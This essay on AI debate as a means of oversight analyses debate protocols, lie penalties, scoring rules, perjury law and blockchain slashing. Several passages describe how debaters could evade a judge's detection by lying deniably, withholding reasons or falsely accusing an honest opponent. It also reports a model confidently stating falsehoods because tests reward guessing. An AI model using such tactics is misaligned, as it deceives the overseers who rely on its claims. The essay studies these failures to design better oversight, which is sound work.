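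In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers in the field support it. Each part of her argument is a claim that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false claim. If there are many papers and she says that two thirds of them support the assumption, the minimum chance is (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

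Suppose she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it. If even one of those 50 doesn't, she loses her majority, but checking one at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. Under the new rule, he can win without checking any by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each part a weight. He keeps the total weight as low as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. This lowest total is the argument's sensitivity, which equals the smallest *ρ* for which the argument is *ρ*-stable. Bob then picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers have a combined weight of at least 1 out of *ρ*, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*. In the example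 with 66 papers, each paper has a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9.

If the debate has several levels, Bob has to pick a false part at each one. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, his chance of catching a lie is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64 per run. The chance of missing it in every one of *n* runs is at most (63/64)^*n*, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. By comparison, three levels with 99 parts each produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. The number of runs rises quickly as Alice's claimed majority shrinks:

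| Share of papers said to support the claim | Minimum chance that one check finds a false paper | Minimum chance of catching a lie in a three-level run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 8.8% | 33 |
| Two thirds | 25% | 1.6% | About 190 |
| 60% | 17% | 0.46% | About 650 |
| 50 of 99 | 2% | 0.0008% | About 370,000 |

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn how people would judge a claim is to ask them. With three levels and a sensitivity of at least 4 at each split, Bob and the judge must check at least 58 bottom-level claims between them to be right 95% of the time.

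The new protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each individual question, and each side has an honest strategy that works whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best probabilities depend on how Alice behaves, which makes training harder.

Whether Alice deserves to lose for making a sensitive argument depends on the subject. Li and colleagues argue that we should distrust a conclusion that rests on many fuzzy judgements if one wrong judgement would reverse it. This is convincing for a majority of 50 papers to 49, but less so for a contract, where a single clause can matter a great deal. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras cite misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The claim that every clause is sound is very sensitive, but it may be what the client needs to know. The protocol that requires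 a complete written argument handles this case better, provided the opponent can read the whole contract.

The new protocol also gives Bob so little to do that Alice may not need an opponent. He doesn't have to know which papers are bad, and a neutral program could calculate the weights and choose at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can sometimes manage with a single AI system. Suppose a result can be wrong only when more than 10% of the human judgements behind it are wrong. If the result is wrong, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong judgement. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make a result robust in this way. But if the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all, and an opponent who knows where the mistake is can save her a lot of work.

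### When the honest debater is wrong about a part

These guarantees mostly cover a debater who is right throughout, not one who says only what he believes and is sometimes mistaken. The protocols differ in which errors they tolerate:

| Protocol | Errors it tolerates | What the debater defending a true claim must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Small errors in predicting human judgements | Every step, with each prediction close to the true value |
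| Prover-estimator debate | Bob's uncertainty about which part is false | Every part that might come up |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Bob's ignorance of which part is false | Every part that might come up |

In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater whose estimate is within 1/(8*d*) of the true value will survive a challenge at least 98% of the time. When *K* is 1, this means an error of less than 0.08 percentage points. The protocol protects the debater from ordinary sampling error, but not from a real misunderstanding of how people would judge a study. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this may assume too much skill, and leave the case of less accurate debaters as an open problem.

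Prover-estimator debate requires more knowledge from Alice than from Bob. An honest Bob can be unsure about everything as long as Alice can't predict the direction of his errors, but the guarantee assumes that Alice knows whether each part is true. It allows for a small share of questions on which she doesn't, though she may lose those debates.

The protocol by Li and colleagues can make an honest Alice lose. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim but is mistaken about three of them. The real number is 63, so her conclusion is still correct. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and the judge checks it. He has a 4.5% chance of picking one of her mistakes, and if he does, she loses that run. If Bob repeats the check ten times and one exposed falsehood loses the whole debate, her chance of losing is 37%. A liar who falsely counted 17 papers would lose 95% of the time. Ten checks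 separate the two quite well, but more checks would make honest debaters like Alice lose more often unless the judge waits for several exposed errors before ruling against them.

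## Whether the first exposed falsehood should lose the debate

Protocols that narrow a dispute end with one check, and a debater whose claim fails it loses. A strict lie penalty extends this to every statement a debater makes, including those that don't affect the answer. This rule is easy for a judge to apply, and there is a good argument that skilled debaters would respond to it by being honest. But a debater can avoid the penalty by saying very little or by telling lies that nobody can check, and the debater with the right answer sometimes lies too.

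### The case for the strict penalty

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed telling judges to punish a debater whose opponent shows that he has been misleading, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. The punishment is meant to make misleading statements less attractive in later debates.

Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater she catches lying loses. If both debaters agree on a claim, she accepts it, because an honest debater would have objected to a false one.

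These instructions make her work easier because she may need only two conflicting answers, or one statement she can check, to catch a lie. She would have to understand displacement to decide which of two cases about a melting iceberg is stronger overall.

Barnes and her colleagues knew that both debaters might lie. Their defence of the assumption is about how debaters would learn to behave. Suppose that under this rule an honest debater beats any dishonest one more than half the time, and that the debaters are otherwise equally matched. There are three possibilities:

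- If both lie, at least one of them wins no more than half of their debates, and he would do better by becoming honest.
- If only one lies, he wins less than half, and he could raise his share to half by becoming honest.
- If both are honest, each wins half, and either would do worse by starting to lie.

Only the last situation is stable. The judge may make bad decisions when both debaters lie, but this doesn't change the best strategy. The argument requires that debaters can choose their own answers, since a debater assigned a wrong answer can't become honest without conceding.

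The accuracy of a single verdict depends on how often the judge catches the side with the right answer saying something false. Suppose she catches the wrong side in half of all debates, and catching one side doesn't affect her chance of catching the other. When she catches only one side and rules against it, she is always correct if she never catches the right side. If she catches the right side in 5% of debates, these rulings are correct 95% of the time. Their accuracy falls to 80% if she catches it in 20% of debates, and to 50% if she catches it in half.

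### What to tell the judge

Before proposing his turn-by-turn scores, Demski considered what instructions a human judge should follow. He wanted instructions that make honesty the best strategy for well-trained debaters and reward improvement in debaters who are still unskilled. A person also had to be able to follow the instructions at both stages.

Demski objected that the obvious instruction, to vote for whichever side seems more likely to be right, doesn't reliably punish lying. A judge can catch a debater in a lie and still think his answer is more likely to be right. The instruction also doesn't reward a good argument that fails to change her mind.

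The rule also works badly if one debater answers first. Once well trained, that debater will usually take the best answer and leave his opponent a worse one. A judge who knows this will trust the first debater and discount the opponent's criticism, so the first debater no longer has much reason to be careful about what he says.

Another option is to treat a statement as true unless the opponent refutes it, so debaters have to respond to criticism. But a refutation also stands unless refuted, which gives the last speaker a large advantage. Demski quickly rejected this option.

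Demski's third candidate was a strict penalty, under which the first debater to say something the judge believes is false loses. The opponent may help the judge see that a statement is false. If neither debater says anything the judge believes is false, she votes for the side that seems right. Demski initially thought this would train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer, but he changed his mind after imagining a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers.

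In his example, the judge can add only two numbers, and the debate is too short for her to work through the whole list. Suppose the correct total is 91. The debate goes roughly like this:

1. The first debater says that the total is 92, and gives no reason.
2. The second says that it is 91, because the first half of the list adds up to 50 and the second half to 41.
3. The first calls this a lie, but doesn't say which half is wrong.
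4. The second asks him to support his own total, and he refuses.

The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but she can't check either half. She hasn't caught either debater in a falsehood, so she votes for the one she trusts more. She trusts the first debater more because he had the first choice of answer, so he wins with the wrong total.

The second debater gave his opponent three figures to attack, while the first gave only one, which nobody could disprove in the time available. If the first exposed falsehood loses the debate, debaters are safer withholding their reasons than giving them.

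Demski considered hiding from the judge which debater had answered first. A reader suggested assigning "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other, and Demski agreed that this would remove much of his objection to voting for the more plausible side. But neither change would help the judge choose between 91 and 92 if one debater refused to explain his total.

### Making silence count against a debater

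Christiano replied that the judge should draw conclusions from what debaters leave unchallenged. If time remains and nobody challenges a statement, she assumes the speaker could have defended it in a debate one step shorter. If no time remains, she makes her best guess. If a debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement, and she decides the whole debate on it.

The first debater can no longer win by calling his opponent a liar. If he challenges neither half of the list, the judge accepts 50 and 41, adds them and rejects 92. If he challenges the first half, the second debater splits it into two quarters, and the first must again accept both figures or challenge one. With 1,024 numbers, nine splits reduce the list to a pair that the judge can add herself. She can therefore rule against the first debater for failing to defend his total, without deciding whether he lied.

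This works only if the debate is long enough and the debaters are good at spotting falsehoods. Christiano accepted that the judge's assumption would be wrong early in training. Even later in training, an unchallenged statement shows only that the opponent did not expect to gain much by challenging it. He called it an open research question what a judge should conclude when two conflicting answers could both survive a debate of a given length.

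Demski also worried that a debater who knows he has the last turn can say something false without risk of exposure, so Demski suggested ending debates at random. A strict penalty does not deter such a statement, but a judge following Christiano's instructions should give it little weight unless she can check it herself.

Christiano pointed Demski to the 2019 rules, which answered some of his questions. Demski still doubted that debaters would break arguments into checkable parts, because they might instead argue in a circle too long for the debate to expose. Christiano replied that a judge who is unsure of the last claims in such an argument should stay unsure of everything that rests on them.

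Christiano also mentioned newer rules his team was developing. After settling a disputed subclaim, the debaters would return to the original question and could make new arguments. A debater who had made an untenable claim would receive a separate penalty. The judge could then punish a falsehood without letting it decide the whole debate.

### Debaters who lie less but still lie

Barnes and colleagues had another worry about their rule. The argument for it compares complete honesty with dishonesty, but AI systems learn by small improvements. Early in training, both debaters may say many false things. If judges reliably prefer only a completely honest debater, a system that cuts its falsehoods from ten per debate to five may win no more often than before. Training would then not reinforce the improvement, and the system might never learn to be completely honest.

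A reader replied that, if many debates end when someone exposes a lie, the debater who lies more blatantly will usually be caught first. Suppose that in each round the judge has a 20% chance of catching Ana in a lie and a 10% chance of catching Ben, and that the debate continues if the judge catches both in the same round. If the debate has no length limit, the judge catches Ana first 69% of the time. Ben therefore gains a lot from lying less often, even though he also lies.

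The reader added that this depends on how strict judges are about irrelevant points, because a debater who is about to be caught will say that the point doesn't matter. The strict penalty has an advantage here, because a judge who forgives lies about minor matters gives debaters less reason to stop telling them.

However, Ben can lower his 10% either by telling fewer lies or by telling lies that are harder to expose, and the judge rewards both equally.

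An experiment by the economists Tergiman and Villeval suggests that people do the second. Almost 600 participants played project managers and investors. Only the managers knew what their projects were worth, and they could exaggerate to attract money. According to AMSE, the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, the great majority of participants lied at least once. In versions where the same manager and investor stayed together, managers had a reputation to protect, and they replaced lies that investors could later detect with deniable ones. In the ferry debate, Ana might stop saying that the ferry was at sea by 9:00 and say instead that, as far as she could tell, it had looked ready to leave by then.

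### When better detection leads to more lying

Economists have studied a simpler situation with one speaker, one listener, no opponent and a known chance that the listener finds out when the speaker lies. Min and Ederer (2025) found in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* that a speaker may lie more as detection improves.

In their example, a politician always wants war, but voters want it only when it would be good for them. War would be good on 100 of 300 occasions, and only the politician knows which. Voters support war if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The politician commits himself in advance to a policy about how often to lie, and the voters know the policy.

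If he always said "war is good", voters would ignore him, because he would be right only a third of the time. His best policy is to say it on all 100 occasions when war is good and on 100 of the 200 when it is bad. The statement is then true half the time, which is just enough for voters to support him, and he gets 200 wars.

Now suppose fact-checkers have a 25% chance of exposing each lie. If the politician kept to his policy, they would expose 25 of his 100 lies. Of the 175 remaining statements that war is good, 100 (57%) would be true. Voters would trust him more than he needs them to, so he could tell more lies until 100 again went unexposed.

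| Chance that a lie is exposed | Lies told on the 200 bad occasions | Lies exposed | Bad wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 133 | 33 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Fact-checkers with a 50% chance of exposing each lie catch 100 lies, but voters end up with as many bad wars as they would without fact-checkers. Above 50%, the politician is already lying every time war would be bad, so he can't lie more often in those cases, and better detection starts to reduce the number of bad wars. At 75%, it falls to 60. He then also sometimes says that war is bad when it would be good, because voters who learn that this is a lie will support the war.

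Min and Ederer found a similar pattern when the detector sometimes flags true statements as lies. In a version with more than two possible states of the world, even perfect detection didn't change how well either side did. A listener who learns that a statement is false still doesn't know which of the other possibilities is true. In a debate, the opponent can at least say what he thinks is true.

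Better detection can even make the listener worse off if the speaker sometimes breaks his policy. Suppose the politician is bound by it only a third of the time. When the chance of exposure is just below 25%, voters don't believe him when he says that war is good, so if it would be good, he says that it is bad and hopes that fact-checkers expose the lie. Voters make the right decision about 75% of the time. When the chance is slightly above 25%, they can believe him again, so he goes back to telling as many lies as they will tolerate, and they make the right decision only 67% of the time.

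The politician lies so freely because, on a bad occasion, he gets no war if fact-checkers expose him and would get none by telling the truth either. A strict lie penalty has the same weakness against a debater who has the wrong answer and expects to lose if he is honest, since the worst it can do is make him lose the debate. To deter him, the rule-maker would need a further penalty, such as deducting points from his next debate. The strict penalty works better on a debater who could win honestly, or who can still choose an answer that he won't have to lie about.

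Other models are more encouraging. In one by Dziuda and Salas, where the speaker can't commit to a policy in advance, better detection reduces lying. In *Lies and consequences* (2019), Balbuzanov studied a speaker whose interests partly agree with the listener's. He found that the speaker may reveal everything she knows even if the listener detects fewer than half of all lies.

It isn't clear which model best describes debates between AI systems. Debaters who want only to win share no interest with the judge, so Balbuzanov's result may not apply to them. A trained system has fairly stable habits, and judges can learn how often it lies, which somewhat resembles the politician's commitment. But none of these models includes an opponent who is trying to expose the speaker, as a debate does.

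### Markets with and without a ban on false statements

Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999), in *Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets*, tested a perfect ban on false statements in a laboratory market. Sellers knew the quality of their assets, and buyers knew only how common each quality was. In such a market, buyers may offer too little for owners of good assets to be willing to sell. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

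- **No communication:** sellers could say nothing about quality.
- **Cheap talk:** a seller could name any set of possible qualities, whether or not it included the true one.
- **Antifraud:** a seller could name any set, as long as it included the true quality.

Both kinds of communication made the market more efficient than silence did. Under cheap talk, however, sellers often exaggerated, and buyers who relied on their claims often paid too much, so sellers gained at the buyers' expense. The antifraud rule ended this transfer of wealth and made the market even more efficient.

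This result supports banning falsehoods, because real buyers did not discount exaggerated claims enough to protect themselves. The voters in Min and Ederer's model know exactly how much the politician lies, so such models may underestimate how much a ban helps ordinary judges.

The antifraud rule still allowed sellers to be vague. Someone with a poor asset could not call it good, but he could say it was "poor or good". A careful buyer should take this to mean that it is poor, because the owner of a good asset would have said "good". Under Christiano's instructions, a debater's failure to answer counts against him for the same reason. Without some rule like this, a ban on falsehoods encourages debaters to say as little as the debater who claimed the numbers added up to 92.

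A ban on false statements looks better in the market than it would in a debate, because the antifraud rule made them impossible and nobody had to detect them. Sellers also knew the true quality of their assets, so they could not break the rule by honest mistake.

### The right answer loses because of a lie

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) chose not to tell judges to punish lies as heavily as possible, because debaters make mistakes and a judge can't always tell whether someone has lied. Two people who had read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who saw only the passages they quoted from the story, was asked for the probability that each answer was correct.

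The judges developed a similar rule anyway. They usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the debater caught lying had the right answer.

The question was about a story called "Stalemate in Space", in which Evelyn tries to deceive Perat, a nobleman who can read minds. One debater argued that Perat had seen her true thoughts and was manipulating her. The other argued, correctly, that she had fooled him and he trusted her. The judge's probability for the correct answer changed as follows:

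| Stage | What happened | Probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | The judge had seen only the question and the two answers | 50% |
| Round 1 | Each side quoted a passage about Perat reading Evelyn's mind | 35% |
| Round 2 | The opponent said that Perat had made Evelyn shoot her father. The debater with the correct answer said that another woman had killed him, and showed that Perat had seen false memories | 75% |
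| Round 3 | The opponent quoted a passage to show that Evelyn was on the balcony where the shooting took place | 33% |
| Round 4 | The debater with the correct answer tried to prove that the other woman existed, using a passage from after the killing | 1% |

The judge observed that this last passage did not show that another woman was on the balcony, and gave the wrong answer a probability of 99%. Michael and colleagues report that the debater had lied deliberately and lost because of it.

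The lie was unnecessary. Evelyn could have shot her father and still have fooled Perat, so the debater could have admitted the shooting and relied on the false memories. The result was useful as training because it gave the debater a good reason not to lie next time. But anyone who needed the answer would have received the wrong one, with great confidence.

A less severe response would have been more accurate here. The judge could have stopped believing this debater about the shooting and still considered the quotation about false memories, which was genuine. The scoring also penalized overconfidence heavily. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small deduction for each extra round. Going from 33% to 1% lowered the score by about five points, while a judge who stayed at 50% would have lost only one point in total, before the deduction.

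The side with the right answer was caught saying something false in only 8% of the human debates that judges decided wrongly, or about two debates. But these judges could overlook a falsehood, which a strict penalty would not allow. In other debates, the side with the wrong answer persuaded the judge that its honest opponent had lied. A strict penalty would encourage this tactic, because one successful false accusation would win the debate.

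Michael and colleagues expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. A more skilled debater might have seen that the truth about the shooting did not harm the case. But a more skilled opponent would also be better at making an honest debater look like a liar, so the penalty will become more reliable only if judges can still tell honest debaters from liars.

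## Sparing honest speakers who make mistakes

An honest debater who gets 2% of his claims wrong and makes 30 claims will say at least one false thing in 45% of his debates. The chance that all 30 are true is 0.98^30, or 55%, if his errors are independent of one another. Under a strict lie penalty, an opponent who could expose every error would beat him in nearly half of his debates, even if he had the right answer each time. Longer debates are worse for him:

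| Share of claims that are false | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To keep the risk of making a false claim in a 30-claim debate below 5%, an honest debater could get no more than about one claim in 600 wrong. Honest witnesses in memory experiments were wrong far more often. A rule-maker who wants to spare honest debaters therefore has to forgive some falsehoods, and every way of doing so also lets some liars through.

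### Counting before punishing

The simplest remedy is to wait for more than one exposed falsehood. Suppose the judge checks 20 of a debater's claims at random, and that 2% of an honest side's claims are false and 25% of a liar's. The binomial formula gives the chance that each side loses:

| Exposed falsehoods needed to lose | Honest side loses | Liar loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 6% | 98% |
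| 3 | 0.7% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 77% |

Waiting for the third falsehood almost eliminates punishment of honest debaters, but it raises the share of liars who escape from 0.3% to 9%. If 100 of 1,000 debaters are liars, a judge who acts on the first falsehood rules against about 300 honest debaters and nearly all the liars. A judge who waits for the third rules against 6 honest debaters and 91 liars.

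With these numbers, a single falsehood in 20 checks is evidence of honesty. An honest side produces exactly one 27% of the time and a liar only 2% of the time, because a liar would usually produce more. Two falsehoods are about equally likely from either side. Three are about 21 times as likely from a liar, so three is a natural threshold.

The calculation assumes that honest errors are independent, but often they are not. Suppose an honest debater makes no errors in nine debates out of ten, but in the tenth he has misread a source and 20% of his claims are false. Overall, 2% of his claims are still false, but he now reaches three strikes in 8% of his debates instead of 0.7%. The judge could treat several errors with one cause as a single error. If Ben gave ten wrong times because his clock was slow, she would count one mistake. But she then has to decide what caused each error, and a liar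 will also claim that his false statements had a common cause.

It also assumes that the liar doesn't adapt. A liar who cuts his share of false claims from 25% to 5% reaches three strikes only 8% of the time, and one who tells exactly two lies never does. He can use those two lies on the claims that matter most, whereas honest errors may fall on any claim.

The number of strikes needed to lose also has to grow with the number of checks. With 100 checks, a three-strike rule would make the honest side lose 32% of the time, about as often as a one-strike rule with 20 checks. A ten-strike rule with 100 checks would wrongly condemn fewer than one honest side in 10,000. It would also miss fewer than one liar in 10,000, provided the liar's statements were still false 25% of the time.

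### Scaling the penalty to confidence

Counting errors treats a guess and a solemn assurance alike. A rule-maker can instead base the penalty for an error on how sure the speaker should be before speaking.

A strict penalty already makes debaters consider their confidence, but it oddly gives the debater with the stronger case more reason to keep quiet. Suppose Ben has an 80% chance of winning, and one more claim would raise it to 85% if true but lose him the debate if false. He should make the claim only if he is more than 94% sure of it (80/85). If the claim would instead raise his chance from 40% to 45%, he would need to be only 89% sure (40/45).

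A fixed scale avoids this. Let a true claim earn 1 point, let silence or "I don't know" earn 0, and let a false claim lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold the judge announces beforehand. A speaker who thinks his claim is true with probability *p* expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from making it. This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So he should speak only if he is more than *t* confident. With *t* at 50%, a false claim costs 1 point. At 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9.

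In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed this rule for testing AI systems. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess might be right, so a system scores best by always guessing. Kalai and his colleagues argue that this is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, and the other gave partial credit for admitting ignorance.

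They want each question to state the threshold, since a speaker who doesn't know the penalty cannot tell when to stay silent. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) departs from this advice in scoring commercial systems that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, and the companies did not know the rule. That is a reasonable way to learn how products behave with ordinary users, but it would be unfair in a contest.

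The threshold rule reveals only whether a speaker's confidence is above or below *t*. A proper scoring rule asks for the confidence itself and gives the highest average score for reporting it truthfully. One can build such a rule out of thresholds. Ben states a confidence *r*, and the judge then draws *t* at random between 0 and 1. His claim counts only if *r* is above *t*. She awards 1 − *t* for a true claim and deducts *t* for a false one, which is the earlier rule multiplied by 1 − *t*. Averaged over every possible *t*, Ben gains *r* − *r*²/2 if the claim is true and loses *r*²/2 if it is false. If he really believes it with probability *p*, he expects

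*pr* − *r*²/2,

which is highest when *r* = *p*. Apart from its scale and a term Ben cannot affect, this is the score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. It would put a price on the statements of confidence that Irving and colleagues suggested debaters should make.

An honest debater who makes a mistake under such a rule loses some points and continues the debate. With *t* at 75%, a debater who is right 98% of the time averages +0.92 points per claim, while a liar who makes false claims 25% of the time averages zero.

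These figures assume that the judge finds out about every falsehood. Suppose she exposes each one with probability *q*, and an unexposed falsehood earns the same point as a truth. To keep the threshold at *t*, the penalty has to rise to

1/((1 − *t*)*q*) − 1.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points if she exposes every falsehood, 7 if she exposes half, and 39 if she exposes a tenth. No single penalty suits every lie. If she sets it at 7, a liar still gains an average of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points from a lie with only a 10% chance of exposure.

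The rule also penalizes honest people who are overconfident. Someone who makes only claims he is 95% sure of, but is right about 80% of them, loses an average of 1 point per claim when *t* is 90%, even though he said only what he believed. This is defensible because overconfident claims mislead a judge even when they are honest, but it means that confidence-scaled penalties protect only the honest speakers who are also careful. The penalties also work only while a debater cares about his points. A debater who cares only about winning, and who is behind near the end, has little reason not to gamble on a claim he half believes.

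### What perjury law asks

Courts punish false testimony far more severely than any debate judge could, so the law protects honest witnesses in several ways. Under the main federal statute, *Perjury generally* in the U.S. Code, a witness commits perjury if he willfully states under oath any material matter "which he does not believe to be true". In 1970 Congress added a second offence, in the Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court*, which requires that the witness made the false statement knowingly. Congress wanted to avoid some of the older law's technicalities and make prosecution easier, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). Each offence carries a fine or, in most cases, up to five years in prison.

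Ben's statement that the warning came at 9:10 would not have been a crime under either statute, because he believed it. The requirement that a false statement be material protects people who lie about irrelevant details. It would not have helped Ben, because the time of the warning was half of what the court had to decide.

If a witness makes two material statements under oath that cannot both be true, the second statute does not require prosecutors to prove which one was false. Honest people often contradict themselves, but Congress added a defence for a witness who believed each statement when he made it. In *United States v. Porter* (1993), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction under this provision.

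With that defence, the provision would work for Ben's two times, because a judge would only have to decide whether the speaker changed his mind or lied on one of the two occasions, not which time is false.

A witness can also escape prosecution under the second statute by admitting, in the same continuous proceeding, that his statement was false. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes* explains that asking to clarify or add to earlier testimony is not enough. Under the text of the statute, the admission protects him if the falsehood has not yet substantially affected the proceeding "or" if it has not yet become clear that someone has exposed it or will. Several appeals courts require both conditions, but the one covering part of the Midwest took "or" literally in 1994 and accepted either.

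In the ferry debate, Ben's correction would count on both readings because he produced the coastguard's log himself, before Ana had challenged him and before the judge had relied on 9:10. If Ana had produced the log first, most of these courts would say he was too late. The stricter reading stops a liar from waiting to see whether anyone catches him, but it also leaves him no legal reason to admit the lie once he knows he has been caught. Honest speakers often learn of their errors from their opponents, so in a debate the stricter reading would rule out many sincere corrections. Those speakers would then have to rely on the separate defence that they believed what they said.

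Under the older statute, taking a statement back is not a complete defence, only evidence of what the witness intended. The Department is more lenient than the law and advises prosecutors that they should not normally charge a witness whom they have invited to correct his testimony, even if he no longer qualifies for protection.

All this depends on proving what someone believed, and prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A debate judge has minutes to decide and often has no evidence of a speaker's beliefs beyond the disputed statements.

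### A misleading truth under oath

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court considered how far perjury law should reach. Samuel Bronston owned a film company with bank accounts in several countries. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months.

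Every word of Bronston's answer was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and had paid in and drawn out more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury on the theory that he had answered about the company to suggest he had never had an account of his own.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Burger accepted that the answer may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade", but held that the lawyer should have noticed that it did not answer the question, and that one more question would have produced the truth. Sincere witnesses under pressure also miss the point of a question when they misunderstand it or read too much into it. If juries could convict for an intent to mislead, witnesses would be held responsible for the lawyer's poor questions. Burger cited a history of perjury which found that, when it first became a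 crime, the need to avoid penalties so severe that they discouraged people from testifying outweighed all other policies.

He also drew on Montesquieu, who had asked why France punished perjury with death while England used only the pillory. Montesquieu answered that an English defendant could call his own witnesses, so a false witness was less dangerous there. This is a good argument for mild penalties in any adversarial dialogue where the opponent can expose falsehoods.

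The ruling does not protect every answer that contains some truth. The trial judge had given the example of someone who entered a store 50 times in a day but, when asked how many times, answered five. Burger doubted that this was even technically true, because one has to judge an answer by the question it responds to. Unlike Bronston's reply, "five times" also gives the questioner no hint that something is missing.

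A rule-maker should be careful about applying *Bronston* to debate. Burger noted that fraud law punishes people for creating a false impression with true statements because they choose and arrange those statements themselves, whereas a witness answers lawyers' questions. A debater both answers questions and chooses what to say. When Ben questions Ana, he can press her if she evades. But when she volunteers the captain's record, she chooses the true but misleading statement herself, so the fraud standard fits better. The judge would then have to infer what she intended, which is the inquiry Burger wanted to keep away from juries.

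### Isolated and widespread faults

Another approach ignores belief and looks at how many faults occur together. Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, applies such a rule to contradictions. Operators run programs called validators, which sign votes on which blocks of transactions belong in the ledger. Each validator usually has a deposit of 32 ether (ETH), the ledger's currency. If a validator signs two conflicting votes, or proposes two blocks for the same time slot, anyone can prove it by producing both signatures. The network then "slashes" the validator, destroying part of its deposit and removing it.

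According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, on Ethereum's official website, a validator with 32 ETH immediately loses 0.0078125 ETH. On the eighteenth day it receives a correlation penalty, which depends on how many others the network has slashed at around the same time. Ben Edgington sets out the formula in eth2book.info's *Slashing*. If *B* is the validator's deposit, *S* the total deposits slashed in the 18 days before and after, and *T* the deposits of all active validators, the penalty is the smaller of *B* and

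3*SB*/*T*.

Ignoring rounding, a validator with 32 ETH therefore loses:

| Share of all deposits slashed in the period | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

One validator that contradicts itself does little harm, but if a third of them do so together, they may be trying to make two conflicting versions of the ledger final. Neuder and Monnot (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, pointed out that rounding made the penalty for an isolated fault zero at the time. Slashed validators also lose a little for the votes they miss while they wait to leave. Lido's *Slashing prevention* puts the typical total at about 0.3 ETH, or 1% of the deposit.

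Most slashings on Ethereum seem to have been accidental, although *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* describes the forbidden actions as "very difficult to do accidentally" and a sign of malicious intent. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found 248 slashings by May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. By mid-2026, Rated Network's *Slashings* listed 573, from 151 separate incidents. As far as Edgington could determine, every case but one came from an operator who ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps as a backup. If the most recent cases are similar, more than 99% of the validators punished belonged to honest operators.

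The penalty may still have deterred attackers, but the figure shows that even a signed contradiction can be a poor guide to motive. Edgington thought the initial penalty, then up to 1 ETH, was "unduly harsh" on small operators.

Leniency towards isolated faults can leave a deliberate attacker with only a small penalty, as the one deliberate case shows. Edgington says only that the validator attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks from the programs that build them to the validators that propose them. This was apparently the April 2023 attack in which, according to Flashbots' *Post mortem*, someone stole about $20 million from automated traders. An isolated slashing at that time cost little more than 1 ETH.

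Grouping also fails to separate malice from error, because one honest mistake can cause many faults. In September 2025 the network slashed 39 validators belonging to the company Ankr within a short time. SSV Labs, which develops software the validators used, reported that Ankr traced the problem to a maintenance error that left a second copy running. The correlation penalty was negligible because 39 validators is a tiny group under the formula. But if a bug in widely used software made a third of all validators sign conflicting votes, their operators would lose their entire stake without having lied.

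Polkadot is another such network. Its rules, *Offenses and Slashes*, recommend harsher penalties for offences that require coordination than for those more likely to be accidents. They cap the penalty for isolated honest misconduct at 0.1% of the deposit. Participants have 27 days to vote to reverse a penalty, which gives an operator time to show what went wrong.

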